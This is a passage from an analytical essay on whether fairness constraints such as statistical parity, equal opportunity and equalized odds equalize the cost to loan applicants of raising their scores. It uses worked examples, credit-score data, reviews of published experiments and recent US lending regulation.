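A constructed example, which is not in their paper, shows why. The disadvantaged group's scores are spread evenly from 40 to 60, and the advantaged group's from 40 to 100. The disadvantaged group's scores are lower throughout the distribution, so this is a feature disadvantage in the strict sense. Raising a score by one point costs 1 in both groups. The lender sets the threshold at 50 for the disadvantaged group and 57.3 for the advantaged group. It rejects half of the disadvantaged group, with an average shortfall of 5 points, for a burden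 of 2.5. It rejects about 29 percent of the advantaged group, with an average shortfall of about 8.7 points, for the same burden of 2.5. The burden gap is zero, although the lender selects 50 percent of the disadvantaged group and 71 percent of the advantaged group.

The first step of the argument fails here, because the statistical rate is −21 percentage points even though the disadvantaged group's threshold is more than 7 points lower. When one group's scores are lower throughout, equal selection rates require a lower threshold for that group. The lender can raise the threshold somewhat from that level, which makes the statistical rate negative, and still keep it below the other group's.

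If the lender in this example equalized selection rates at one half by raising the advantaged group's threshold to 70, that group's burden would rise to 7.5, while the disadvantaged group's burden would stay at 2.5. The gap would be −5, so parity would overshoot equal costs and leave the advantaged group with the larger burden. Keswani and Celis allow that a negative gap may be desirable to counter historical inequality.

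A correct version of the remark concerns thresholds. Suppose the disadvantaged group's scores are lower throughout and any given change costs its members at least as much as it costs the advantaged group's members. Then the disadvantaged group bears a higher burden at a shared threshold, and raising its threshold can't reduce that burden. To close the gap, the lender therefore has to give the disadvantaged group a lower threshold, but it doesn't have to select both groups at the same rate.

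The original remark does hold under an additional condition: at any common selection rate, the disadvantaged group has a burden at least as high as the other group's. In that case, selecting the disadvantaged group at a lower rate than the other only adds to a burden that is already at least as high. Normal distributions satisfy the condition when the disadvantaged group's spread times its cost per point is at least as large as the advantaged group's. The earlier examples show both possibilities. With the advantaged group's threshold fixed at 60, where the lender accepts half of that group, these thresholds for the disadvantaged group would close the gap:

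| Disadvantaged group | Threshold that closes the gap | Share of the group accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 10, same cost per point | 50.0 | 50% |
| Standard deviation 15, same cost per point | 45.5 | 62% |
| Standard deviation 10, double cost per point | 45.1 | 69% |
| Standard deviation 5, same cost per point | 53.2 | 26% |

To equalize costs in the second and third rows, the lender must accept a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of the advantaged group. In the last row, the share it accepts from the disadvantaged group must be about half the share it accepts from the advantaged group. Keswani and Celis illustrate their theorems with a simulation in which the disadvantaged group's standard deviation is twice the other group's, which is a case where their remark is true.

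With real credit scores, statistical parity may more than close the gap. In the Federal Reserve's figures, Black people's scores are concentrated at the bottom of the scale. To accept half of each group, a lender would need thresholds at roughly the 19th percentile for Black applicants and the 55th for white applicants. If every percentile costs the same to climb and people are spread evenly between the published figures, the average climb would be about 5 percentiles for Black people and 13 for white people, counting those already accepted as zero. This rough estimate depends on a percentile near the bottom costing no more than one in the middle. If each percentile in the lowest fifth cost both groups about 3.4 times as much as a percentile higher up, the groups' average costs would be about equal.

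## Do equal true positive rates or equalized odds do better?

Statistical parity counts everyone in a group, including people who would default. Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, concerns only qualified people, so it should be compared with the burden on qualified people. Barrainkua and colleagues give another reason to look at this burden separately. Rejected applicants who would have repaid the loan have to bear the burden of correcting the lender's mistake.

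The burden among the qualified has the same structure as the burden of a whole group. The rejection rate is now the share of qualified people whom the lender turns down, which is one minus the true positive rate (TPR). With linear costs,

$$B_g^{+}=\alpha_g\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}_g)\,s_g^{+},$$

where s⁺ is the average shortfall among the qualified people whom the lender rejects. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), a survey, describes a similar measure that combines burden with the false negative rate, another name for one minus the true positive rate.

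If the true positive rates are equal, the gap among the qualified is

$$G^{+}=(1-\mathrm{TPR})\,(\alpha_b s_b^{+}-\alpha_a s_a^{+}).$$

This is the shortfall identity from statistical parity, applied only to the scores of qualified people. The gap closes if raising a score by a point costs both groups the same and the distributions of their qualified members' scores have the same shape below the threshold. Otherwise, it closes only if the differences in cost and shape cancel.

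Unlike parity, which can rule out a perfect predictor of repayment, equal opportunity always allows one, and such a predictor would impose no burden on qualified people. More generally, as the true positive rate approaches 100 percent, the burden on qualified people falls to zero in both groups, whatever their manipulation costs. But equal opportunity doesn't require a high true positive rate, and as with parity, a lender can satisfy it by raising only the advantaged group's threshold.

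### Closing the gap for qualified people only

In this constructed example, qualified members of the advantaged group have an average score of 65 and unqualified members an average of 45. Both averages are 10 points lower in the disadvantaged group. All four score distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. Eighty percent of the advantaged group is qualified, compared with 50 percent of the disadvantaged group. Each point costs 1.

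The lender starts with a threshold of 60 for everyone, which accepts 69 percent of qualified advantaged applicants and 31 percent of qualified disadvantaged applicants. It then lowers the disadvantaged group's threshold to 50, which equalizes the true positive rates at 69 percent.

| Burden | Advantaged, threshold 60 | Disadvantaged, threshold 60 | Disadvantaged, threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified members | 2.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
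| Unqualified members | 15.3 | 25.0 | 15.3 |
| Whole group | 4.6 | 16.0 | 8.6 |

The constraint closes the gap among qualified people and nearly halves the disadvantaged group's overall burden. The gap between the whole groups only narrows, from 11.4 to 4.0, because unqualified people start much further below the threshold and make up a larger share of the disadvantaged group. Once the two groups' burdens match among the qualified and among the unqualified, the remaining gap is the difference in the groups' shares of qualified people (0.3) times the difference between the burdens of unqualified and qualified people (13.3).

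The lender could close the gap between the whole groups by lowering the disadvantaged group's threshold further, to about 42.5. Qualified members of that group would then have a burden of 0.5, compared with 2.0 for qualified members of the advantaged group. In this example, the lender can't close both gaps unless it accepts everyone.

With thresholds of 60 and 50, the lender also accepts the same share of unqualified people from each group, about 7 percent. It therefore already satisfies equalized odds, and the gap of 4.0 between the whole groups remains under that stricter constraint.

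### Why one threshold per group is usually not enough

The example satisfies equalized odds easily because the groups differ only by a shift of 10 points, which is the same for qualified and unqualified people. Hardt and colleagues explain the general case with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves.

Each threshold a lender could set for a group gives a point on a graph with the false positive rate along the bottom and the true positive rate up the side. As the lender lowers the threshold, the point moves along a curve from the bottom left corner, where the lender rejects everyone, to the top right, where the lender accepts everyone. If scores were unrelated to repayment, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The better the score separates people who repay from people who default, the more the curve bulges toward the top left corner, where the lender accepts everyone who would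 repay and nobody else.

Equal opportunity requires the lender to choose a point at the same height on each group's curve. A horizontal line crosses both curves, so one threshold per group is enough. Equalized odds requires the same point for both groups. When the curves coincide, as in the example above, any point on them meets this requirement. When they cross, the lender can use the crossing, though Hardt and colleagues warn that this may be a poor tradeoff between the two kinds of error. When one curve stays above the other, they meet only at the corners, where the lender accepts everybody or nobody.

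Suppose the score predicts repayment less well for the disadvantaged group. Its qualified members still average 55, but its unqualified members now average 45, like those of the advantaged group. A threshold of 50 accepts 69 percent of the disadvantaged group's qualified members and 31 percent of its unqualified members. No single threshold for the advantaged group matches both rates. A threshold of 60 also accepts 69 percent of its qualified members, but only 7 percent of its unqualified members. Lowering the threshold to 50 raises the rate for unqualified members to 31 percent, but it also raises the rate for qualified members to 93 percent.

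Hardt and colleagues solve this with randomization. The target point lies on the disadvantaged group's curve, below the advantaged group's. The lender picks two points on the upper curve joined by a straight line through the target, then chooses at random between their thresholds. The advantaged group's error rates are a weighted average of the rates at the two thresholds, so the lender can reach the target by choosing the right odds. In the example, it can toss a fair coin between thresholds of 42.3 and 67.7. Advantaged applicants above 67.7 always get the loan, those below 42.3 never do, and those in between have a 50 percent chance.

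The lender thus randomizes decisions for the group whose repayment it predicts better. This discards information about that group, but the lender can't improve its predictions for the other group without better data. In the credit-score data, Hardt and colleagues found that the scores were most accurate for white borrowers, and that people who would repay had slightly more trouble getting a loan under equalized odds than under equal opportunity, in every racial group. They still see a benefit in the constraint, because a lender held to its accuracy on the worst-predicted group has a reason to collect better data about that group.

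### The cost of a chance

Randomization complicates the definition of burden, which is the minimum cost of getting accepted. An advantaged applicant who reaches the lower threshold has bought a chance of acceptance. To be certain, she has to reach the upper threshold. The same rule therefore gives at least three different burdens for qualified people in the example:

| What the applicant pays for | Advantaged | Disadvantaged | Burden gap |
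|---|---|---|---|
| Any chance of acceptance | 0.04 | 1.98 | 1.9 |
| The threshold that the coin selects | 2.75 | 1.98 | −0.8 |
| Certain acceptance | 5.47 | 1.98 | −3.5 |

The second row holds if the lender tosses the coin and tells each applicant her threshold before she applies. If it tosses the coin afterward, she has to decide without knowing her threshold.

Equal opportunity alone would have closed this gap, since thresholds of 60 and 50 give qualified members of both groups a burden of 1.98. Also requiring equal false positive rates leaves the disadvantaged group's threshold at 50 and its burden unchanged. It changes only the decision rule for the advantaged group, and whether that group is then better or worse off than the other depends on how one counts a chance of acceptance.

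A rational applicant weighs each further climb against the chance it adds. Let p be the probability of acceptance between the lower threshold t₁ and the upper threshold t₂, and let acceptance be worth 1. For someone who starts below both, the payoffs from stopping at each are

$$p-\alpha(t_1-x)\quad\text{and}\quad 1-\alpha(t_2-x).$$

The second is larger only if α(t₂ − t₁) is less than 1 − p. Her starting score x does not affect this comparison, so everyone below the lower threshold prefers the same stopping point, if they move at all. At a cost of 0.05 per point, climbing from 42.3 to 67.7 costs about 1.27 and raises the chance of acceptance by only 0.5, so nobody who starts below 42.3 climbs to the upper threshold. Applicants who start between the thresholds climb to the upper one only if they are within 10 points of it.

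That leaves 22 percent of the advantaged group's qualified members between 42.3 and about 57.7, where they incur no cost and have only a chance of being accepted. An applicant with a score of 57 loses from this. Under equal opportunity she would have reached 60 at a cost of 0.15, for a payoff of 0.85, and now her payoff is 0.5. An applicant with a score of 45 gains, because reaching 60 would have cost her 0.75.

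Real credit scores give more lopsided prices. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, applied the method of Hardt and colleagues to the same credit data for four racial groups at once. Hispanic borrowers had the lowest ROC curve at the chosen point, so they kept a single threshold, while the other three groups each got two. For an applicant who starts with a score of 20 on the 100-point scale, the published thresholds imply these distances:

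| Group | Points to the lower threshold | Chance of acceptance there | Points to certain acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5 | 50% | 30 |
| Black | 3.5 | 97.2% | 65 |
| Asian | 15.5 | 72.8% | 29 |
| Hispanic | 10 | 100% | 10 |

Under this rule, Black applicants look worst off if burden is defined as the score increase needed for certain acceptance, but best off if it is defined as the increase needed for a 90 percent chance. They need by far the largest increase to be certain of acceptance, but the last 61.5 points add less than 3 percentage points to their chance, so hardly anyone would find them worth the cost. The table also shows that randomization isn't limited to the advantaged group. Which groups are randomized depends on how well the score predicts repayment, and Black borrowers had lower scores than white borrowers but did not have the lowest curve at that point.

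### Different rules with the same error rates

The lender can satisfy equalized odds with many different pairs of thresholds, because many lines pass through the same target point. Hardt and colleagues chose the pair with the fewest people between the two thresholds. In the constructed example, the lender could instead give loans to a random 72 percent of advantaged applicants above 46.7 and to nobody below. The error rates would be the same as with the coin toss, but no score would guarantee acceptance, so the burden of certain acceptance would be infinite.

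Small and colleagues show how much this freedom matters in the credit data. They object to the two-threshold rule because it treats nearly identical people very differently. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance of a loan, while one with 25 has a 50 percent chance. An applicant with 49.5 also has a 50 percent chance, despite being far less likely to default than the one with 25. Small and colleagues instead make the probability of acceptance rise smoothly with the score. They fitted four such curves, all with almost exactly the same accuracy and almost equal error rates across groups. The score at which a Black applicant becomes certain of acceptance is 85 under the original rule and 42.5, 82, 44.5 and 32 under the four curves.

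Under a smoothly rising curve, each additional point also improves an applicant's chances, whereas under the two-threshold rule a white applicant gains nothing by moving from 25 to 49. Small and colleagues count this as a benefit of the curve because it encourages people to raise their scores. But if raising a score doesn't make someone more likely to repay, the curve also gives more people a reason to spend money on manipulation.

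### What the experiments have tested

Keswani and Celis mention equalized odds when introducing their question about static constraints, but their theorems and experiments cover only statistical parity and true positive rates. Their classifiers use fixed thresholds, so the bounds on the burden gap don't extend directly to randomized classifiers. A search of preprints found no study that measures burdens under full equalized odds.

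Cavus and Yardimci provide some evidence on true positive rates alone. They reweighted the training data to make classifiers fairer, then measured how far rejected people had to move. In a home-equity credit dataset, reweighting a logistic regression brought the ratio of the groups' true positive rates from 1.33 to exactly 1. Across the whole study, however, the average gap in distance between the groups rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121. This is weaker evidence against equal opportunity than it seems, because reweighting didn't equalize true positive rates everywhere. For a logistic regression on census income data, it moved the ratio from 0.93 to 1.31, so the rates ended up further apart. The distances also combine qualified and unqualified people, and cover only those the classifier rejected.

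Barrainkua and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They used the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then applied a version of Hardt and colleagues' method that starts from yes-or-no predictions and flips some of them at random. They describe the target as equal opportunity, although the method can also enforce equalized odds. They grouped people by race, by gender and by both, and used three algorithms to find the changes a rejected person would need to make. The burden among the qualified in the worst-off group rose in eight of the nine comparisons. For gender, the burden rose from 4.7 to 24.5 with one algorithm, from 6.4 to 13.0 with another, and from 1.3 to 1.7 with the third.

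But the adjusted classifier had a true positive rate of 0.00 for both men and women, so it equalized the rates by accepting almost no qualified people. For race, the average rate was 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.51 over ten runs, which suggests that the classifier accepted nearly all qualified people in some runs and nearly none in others. Hardt and colleagues point out that rejecting everyone trivially satisfies equalized odds, and their method is supposed to avoid this by minimizing the lender's losses. The experiment confirms that equal true positive rates are compatible with very high burdens, but it doesn't show what happens to burdens when a lender equalizes the rates and still makes a useful number of loans.

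## What do the experiments on credit and income data show?

Keswani and Celis tested static constraints in separate experiments on simulated scores, the credit scores that Milli and colleagues had used, and census income data. Only the census experiment compares a classifier's burden gap before and after a constraint. In all three, they assumed the cost of changing a feature rather than measuring it.

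### Simulated scores

The simulation has two groups of 500 people whose scores follow bell curves. The disadvantaged group has a lower average score and twice the standard deviation of the other group, and raising a score by one point has the same cost for everyone. Keswani and Celis looked for the most accurate classifier that kept the statistical rate within a limit, and repeated this 50 times. When they increased both groups' standard deviations, the burden gap grew.

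The formula for bell curves predicts this. Under parity and equal costs per point, the gap is proportional to the difference between the two groups' standard deviations. One standard deviation is always half the other here, so doubling both doubles the gap.

The simulation is a flawed test of parity. Keswani and Celis print the limit on the statistical rate as 0.4 in either direction, which would let the lender accept 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other. They describe the resulting selection rates as close, so 0.4 may be a misprint. If it isn't, some of the gap could come from unequal selection. The labels are also unusual because a person's chance of being qualified depends on where her score falls within her own group's range, so the same score can correspond to different chances in the two groups.

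### Ten thousand pairs of credit-score thresholds

For the second experiment, Keswani and Celis drew about 116,000 scores for white people and 16,000 for Black people from the published score distributions. They used the published default rates to decide at random who would default. They then evaluated every pair of whole-number thresholds from 1 to 100, one for each group, assuming that raising a score by one point had a cost of 1 for everybody.

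When both groups faced the same threshold, the gap was always zero or positive, as the theorem on single thresholds implies. The gap varied much more when the groups had separate thresholds. Among pairs of thresholds that gave the groups nearly equal selection rates, it ranged from −12 to 30. Pairs that strongly favored Black applicants, with a statistical rate above 0.5, had gaps below −10.

Keswani and Celis conclude that nearly equal selection rates do not imply equal burdens, and the range of burden gaps supports this conclusion. But the range includes gaps produced by thresholds that no lender would use. For example, a lender that sets both thresholds at 100 accepts almost nobody, which satisfies parity, and the burden gap then equals the difference between the groups' average scores. That difference is about 27 percentiles in the Federal Reserve's figures, close to the top of the range.

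A rough calculation extends the earlier estimate from the Federal Reserve's figures to more ordinary acceptance rates, using the same assumptions and a cost of 1 per percentile.

| Share of each group accepted | Threshold for Black applicants | Threshold for white applicants | Burden gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8 | 29 | −2 |
| 50% | 19 | 55 | −8 |
| 25% | 41 | 79 | −9 |
| 10% | 62 | 92 | −2 |
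| 5% | 77 | 96 | 8 |
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 27 |

On these assumptions, parity leaves white applicants with the higher average burden unless the lender rejects more than about nine in ten people. Black applicants' scores are bunched near the bottom of the scale, so a threshold that rejects half of them is low, and those it rejects score close to it. At very high rejection rates, the threshold for white applicants is near the top of the scale and can't rise much further, so the two thresholds converge and the gap in burden starts to resemble the one under a shared threshold.

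Parity can also sharply lower the disadvantaged group's own cost, as well as narrowing the gap between groups. Assuming equal costs per point, Black applicants' average burden falls from about 27 percentiles to 5 when a lender replaces a shared threshold at the median with separate ones that accept half of each group.

Keswani and Celis repeated the exercise for qualified people only, comparing the burden gap with the difference in true positive rates. Shared thresholds again gave a burden gap of zero or more, and white borrowers had the higher true positive rate. With some pairs of separate thresholds, Black borrowers had a high true positive rate and the burden gap was low. These results don't show which pair a lender would choose if it had to equalize true positive rates.

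The experiments also used a cost of x′² − x² for moving from x to x′, testing every second threshold. Separate thresholds could again produce smaller gaps than shared ones.

The credit-score experiment doesn't include a lender's choice of thresholds. Keswani and Celis report that the highest accuracy for any pair of thresholds was 88 percent, and that accuracy tended to be higher when the lender selected white applicants at a higher rate. They don't report the gap for the most accurate pair that satisfies parity, the pair a lender under that constraint would presumably want.

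### Before and after a constraint on income data

The third experiment does train classifiers with and without a constraint. The classifiers predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The experiment uses a newer version of the Adult dataset, which Ding and colleagues built from the American Community Survey, and covers about 251,000 Californians surveyed in 2019, 93 percent of them white and 7 percent Black.

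People can change three of the eight features: class of worker (such as private employee or self-employed), occupation and weekly working hours. Keswani and Celis set the costs at 100, 10 and 1 per unit respectively for white people, and doubled all three for Black people. They ruled out changes to the other features, such as age and education, by making them infinitely costly.

The experiments used linear classifiers trained on 100 random splits of the data, with 80 percent of the records in each split used for training. They included an unconstrained classifier, one that required a statistical rate of at least zero, and an existing method for fair logistic regression by Rezaei and colleagues.

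| Classifier | Average statistical rate | Average burden gap |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | −0.11 | 2.23 |
| Method of Rezaei and colleagues | −0.08 | 1.88 |
| Statistical parity | 0.01 | 1.12 |

Parity only halved the burden gap. Keswani and Celis also varied the required statistical rate from −0.5 to 0.5. The gap shrank as the rate rose, but it was still positive on average when the rate was zero. To bring the gap close to zero, they had to constrain it directly.

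The result for the method of Rezaei and colleagues is weak evidence about equal selection, because the method closed only about a quarter of the difference in selection rates that it was supposed to eliminate. The burden gap fell by about a sixth. An institution that adopted the method without checking selection rates could believe it had achieved parity when most of the difference remained.

The results behind these averages may also have varied a lot between splits. Keswani and Celis describe their margins of error as standard errors, and for the parity classifier these are 0.03 for the statistical rate and 0.15 for the burden gap. Over 100 splits, that implies standard deviations of about 0.3 and 1.5. The groups' selection rates would then have been far apart in many splits, in one direction or the other, and some splits would probably have had a negative burden gap. If the margins are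 really standard deviations, the results varied much less.

More seriously, Keswani and Celis report the gap between the groups' burdens but not each group's burden. The gap could have halved because Black people's burden fell, white people's rose, or both. So the experiment shows that a constraint can narrow the gap, but not whether it lowered the disadvantaged group's burden.

Barrainkua and colleagues report the worst-off group's costs in their experiment on the older Adult data. They assumed that a given change costs every group the same. Their adjustment for race was meant to equalize true positive rates, but it also cut the average difference in acceptance rates from 6 percentage points to 1. The table gives the average cost of recourse, counting people the classifier accepts as zero.

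| Algorithm for finding changes | Worst-off group's cost, before and after | Gap between groups, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 115.7 → 98.4 | 28.4 → 17.2 |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 38.3 → 39.7 | 12.3 → 13.2 |
| CCHVAE | 120.0 → 120.0 | 27.0 → 21.2 |

Two of the three algorithms narrowed the gap, but none closed it, and only one lowered the worst-off group's cost. This loosely agrees with the California result, without assuming that one group has a higher cost per unit. But the difference in acceptance rates had a standard deviation of 0.54 over the ten runs, so the average of 1 percentage point does not describe a typical run, and the comparison is weak evidence.

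### How much of the gap comes from doubling the cost?

Keswani and Celis have no run on the income data in which both groups pay the same. A little algebra shows why this matters. Call white people's burden under the parity classifier B. Black people's burden is then B + 1.12. The cost function plays no part in training this classifier, so removing the doubling would leave the classifier as it is and cut Black people's burden in half. The gap would become

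$$\frac{B+1.12}{2}-B=\frac{1.12-B}{2}.$$

With equal costs, the gap would have been negative if white people's burden was more than 1.12, and part of the gap would have remained if it was less. The same is true of the unconstrained classifier, with 2.23 in place of 1.12. Without knowing white people's burden, we can't tell whether parity failed to close the gap because Black people started further from the threshold or because the experiment set their costs twice as high.

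The assumption could also change the result for credit scores. In the rough calculation above, doubling Black applicants' cost per point would move the gap from −8 to about −3 for a lender that accepts half of each group, and from negative to clearly positive for a lender that accepts a quarter.

Experiments can easily introduce the two disadvantages one at a time. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (2025) does so on Adult data, adding a difference in costs between groups as a separate step, but it measures the effects on accuracy and social welfare, not on the burden gap.

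*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) provides evidence that recourse costs can differ between groups even when the classifier ignores group membership. It examines 1,000 loan applicants in a German credit dataset, using a classifier trained without gender. The calculated cost of reversing a rejection could differ even between men and women with the same repayment outcome and similar predicted risk. The comparison doesn't apply a fairness constraint, so it can't show how much parity would reduce such a difference.

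Another problem is that the experiment may mostly measure the cost of working longer hours. The three features have linear but very different costs, so changing occupation would be worthwhile only if the classifier gave it at least ten times the weight of working hours, and changing class of worker only if it had at least a hundred times the weight. Keswani and Celis focus on changes that leave the true label alone, but longer hours usually raise a person's income, which is what the classifier predicts.

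Occupation and class of worker pose a different problem because their categories have no natural order. The cost vector has a single entry for each feature, which suggests that the classifier treats each category as a number. If so, changing occupation counts as moving up or down a scale.

### Has anyone measured the costs?

Keswani and Celis give reasons for expecting Black people to face higher manipulation costs. They cite Cohen-Cole's research on credit card redlining for the claim that Black Americans face higher barriers to credit, and a news report that past discrimination deters many from applying for it. They also cite Vigdor and Clotfelter's study of SAT retaking for the time and money each retake requires. They use these sources to support unequal costs in general, but don't derive the factor of two from them or from anything else.

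Turning such evidence into a factor requires care. A test fee is the same number of dollars for everyone, so it gives a factor above 1 only if cost is measured against what people can afford. A factor may also fail to describe a barrier to credit, since someone whom every bank refuses cannot open another account even at twice the usual cost. The Financial Health Network's finding that Black consumers less often had family help with their credit history suggests which group has the higher cost of manipulation, but not how much higher it is.

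Most theoretical work still assumes that costs differ between groups. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025), for example, assumes that the advantaged group has systematically lower costs.

A field experiment in Nairobi comes closer to measuring what manipulation costs. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, recruited 1,557 people to install an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated digital credit products, which turn phone records into credit scores. In some weeks it paid participants a fixed amount regardless of what they did, and in others it offered a randomly chosen rate for one behavior, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text message sent in the evening. The more people changed a behavior for a given payment, the lower the estimated cost of manipulating it.

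*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports these costs for more than 60 behaviors. On the paper's scale, the cost is 0.03 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one, which requires someone else's cooperation. The cost of changing the average length of your calls is far higher.

Differences between people were much smaller. The cost model includes one group difference, between people who reported advanced technical skills and people who did not. Any given change cost people without those skills about 9 percent more. Technical skill had explained more of the variation than other characteristics in a preliminary analysis. This estimate is fragile. When Björkegren and colleagues repeated the estimation with only one randomly chosen week per person, the average result was in the opposite direction, with a standard deviation about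 twelve times the size of the original effect.

Individuals varied more than these two groups did. A person at the 90th percentile of what Björkegren and colleagues call gaming ability found manipulation about twice as easy as a person at the 10th. A factor of two is therefore a realistic difference between two people, but a large one between group averages by the standard of this experiment. Race in the United States, though, may matter far more than technical skill in Nairobi. If the factor were 1.09 instead of 2, the gap that parity left in the California data would be positive only if white people's burden was below about 1.3.

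The experiment gives better support to the fixed multiple that Milli and colleagues used to define cost disadvantage. If each person has her own multiple that applies to every behavior, people should differ most in the behaviors that are easiest to change. Björkegren and colleagues found this pattern, and the relationship was close to proportional. But the pattern concerns individuals, and a group's average multiple could still vary from one feature to another.

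Linear costs fit the evidence less well. If every additional text cost a person the same amount, she would ignore any payment below that amount and send as many texts as the app would pay for at any payment above it. On average, participants instead changed their behavior roughly in proportion to the payment. This suggests that cost rises with the square of the change, although an average over many people with different linear costs could also look smooth. Björkegren and colleagues call the quadratic form reasonable but imperfect. If costs are also quadratic for credit scores, parity could leave a different gap from the one in the linear experiments.

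The participants were volunteers who owned smartphones, the payments were capped at 1,000 shillings a week, and phone habits are easier to change than a credit history. A similar experiment on credit scores would be slow and expensive. The alternative is to estimate costs with a survey. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how much a typical participant would respond to each payment. Among seven behaviors the team considered for its decision rules, the costs measured in the experiment differed by a factor of about 100, while those implied by the survey differed by a factor of about 1.5. The survey was still accurate enough to improve the predicted performance of a rule for guessing people's income, but it would be a poor substitute for an experiment in measuring the burden gap, which depends directly on how much higher one group's costs are.

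## Can a fairness constraint raise the disadvantaged group's cost?

In the cases so far, the lender could lower the threshold for the disadvantaged group alone. A lender that must apply the same rule to everyone can only move the shared threshold and, if the rule uses several features, change their weights. Either change can bring the groups' selection rates closer together while raising the disadvantaged group's cost of being accepted.

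### Why lenders and employers often need a single rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (U.S. Code, 2011) forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or "use different cutoff scores" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this clause in 1991 to stop "race norming", the practice of scoring candidates relative to others of the same race. The clause makes no exception for adjustments that help a disadvantaged group.

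The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. Special purpose credit programs, which extend credit to underserved groups, have given lenders some room to treat groups differently, but a rule the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published on April 22, 2026 narrows that room. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), for-profit creditors may no longer define these programs by certain protected characteristics. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* gives race, sex and religion as examples.

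The same rule ends liability under the Act for "disparate impact," in which a neutral policy harms one group more than another. Under the Bureau's reading, lenders therefore have one less legal reason to look for a neutral rule with a smaller disparity. The rule's effective date was July 21, 2026, but Greenberg Traurig considered it unclear whether courts would accept the Bureau's interpretation (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

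### Two ways to narrow the same difference

The two groups from the earlier examples have average scores of 60 and 50, and both have a standard deviation of 10 and a cost of 1 per point. The lender starts with a threshold of 58 for everyone and considers two alternatives.

| Shared threshold | Accepted, advantaged / disadvantaged | Difference in selection rates | Advantaged group's burden | Disadvantaged group's burden | Burden gap |
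|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 58% / 21% | 37 points | 3.1 | 9.2 | 6.1 |
| 70 | 16% / 2% | 14 points | 10.8 | 20.1 | 9.3 |
| 40 | 98% / 84% | 14 points | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

A constraint that limits the difference to 14 points allows both 70 and 40. The disadvantaged group's burden more than doubles at 70 and the burden gap grows by half, while the burden and the gap almost disappear at 40.

The difference is zero when the lender accepts everyone, rises to a peak as the threshold increases, and returns to zero when the lender accepts nobody, so two thresholds can produce the same difference. Here the peak is 38 points, at a threshold of 55. A lender at 58 is past the peak, so any increase in its threshold narrows the difference. Lowering the threshold first widens the difference, which doesn't fall below its original level until the threshold is under 52. To bring the difference down to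 30 points, the lender can raise the threshold by about 4 points or lower it by about 10.

Accuracy can also favor the higher threshold. Suppose the groups are equally large, an applicant with a score of 58 has an even chance of repaying, and that chance rises above 58 as quickly as it falls below. Moving the threshold to 70 changes the decision for 30 percent of applicants. Moving it to 40 changes the decision for 51 percent, including people with scores further from 58, for whom the original decision was more likely to be right. A lender that wants the most accurate rule within the 14-point limit will therefore choose 70, though one that also values the number of loans it makes might choose 40.

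The Federal Reserve's credit-score figures show the same pattern. If a lender raises a shared threshold from the median to the 70th percentile, the difference between white and Black selection rates falls from 40 to about 28 percentage points. By the earlier estimate, Black people's average burden at the higher threshold is about 45 percentiles and the burden gap is 23. A threshold between the 14th and 15th percentiles would give the same difference in selection rates, but Black people's average burden would be about 3 percentiles and the gap about 2.

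### How a fair classifier becomes the less fair one

Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, studied a related problem: whether a constraint still makes selection or error rates more equal after people manipulate. They compare a baseline classifier, which maximizes accuracy, with a fair classifier, which maximizes

$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{accuracy}-\lambda\,\lvert M_a-M_b\rvert .$$

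M is each group's selection rate, true positive rate or false positive rate, and λ is the weight on fairness. The lender may use group membership to train the classifier but not to decide on applicants. Both groups have the same cost function. A fairness reversal occurs if the fair classifier has the smaller difference in M between groups before manipulation but the larger one afterward.

When selection depends on a single score, manipulation has the same effect on who gets accepted as lowering the threshold. If applicants can raise their scores by up to 20 points, a threshold of 70 accepts everyone who started at 50 or above. The table shows how this changes the difference in selection rates, in percentage points.

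| Points an applicant can afford to climb | Threshold 58 | Threshold 70 | Threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 38 | 24 | 6 |
| 9 | 32 | 32 | 3 |
| 15 | 20 | 38 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 34 | 0 |

The threshold of 70 is fairer than the threshold of 58 when applicants can raise their scores by less than 9 points, equally fair at 9 points, and less fair above that. The lender narrowed the difference between the groups mainly by rejecting advantaged applicants with scores between 58 and 70. Many of them can raise their scores enough to reach 70, while more of the disadvantaged applicants are too far below it. The threshold of 40 never has this problem, because manipulation brings the lender closer to accepting everyone.

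Estornell and colleagues proved that, with one feature, a reversal occurs for some range of manipulation budgets if and only if the fair classifier has a higher threshold than the baseline. A manipulation budget is the highest manipulation cost an applicant would accept to be approved. The theorem assumes that, as the threshold moves, the classifier's error has a single low point and the difference between groups has a single peak.

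A fair threshold below the baseline is safe because it must also be below the peak. If it were between the peak and the baseline, raising it slightly would improve both accuracy and fairness, so it couldn't have been the best choice. Below the peak, manipulation only shrinks the difference further, and the baseline's difference stays at least as large throughout.

The fair threshold can be higher or lower than the baseline threshold, depending on who is near the baseline. If the baseline is above the peak, the advantaged group makes up a larger share of the people just above the baseline than of the population. Rejecting these people narrows the difference between the groups with little loss of accuracy. Estornell and colleagues proved that, in this case, the best fair threshold is higher than the baseline for some range of fairness weights λ.

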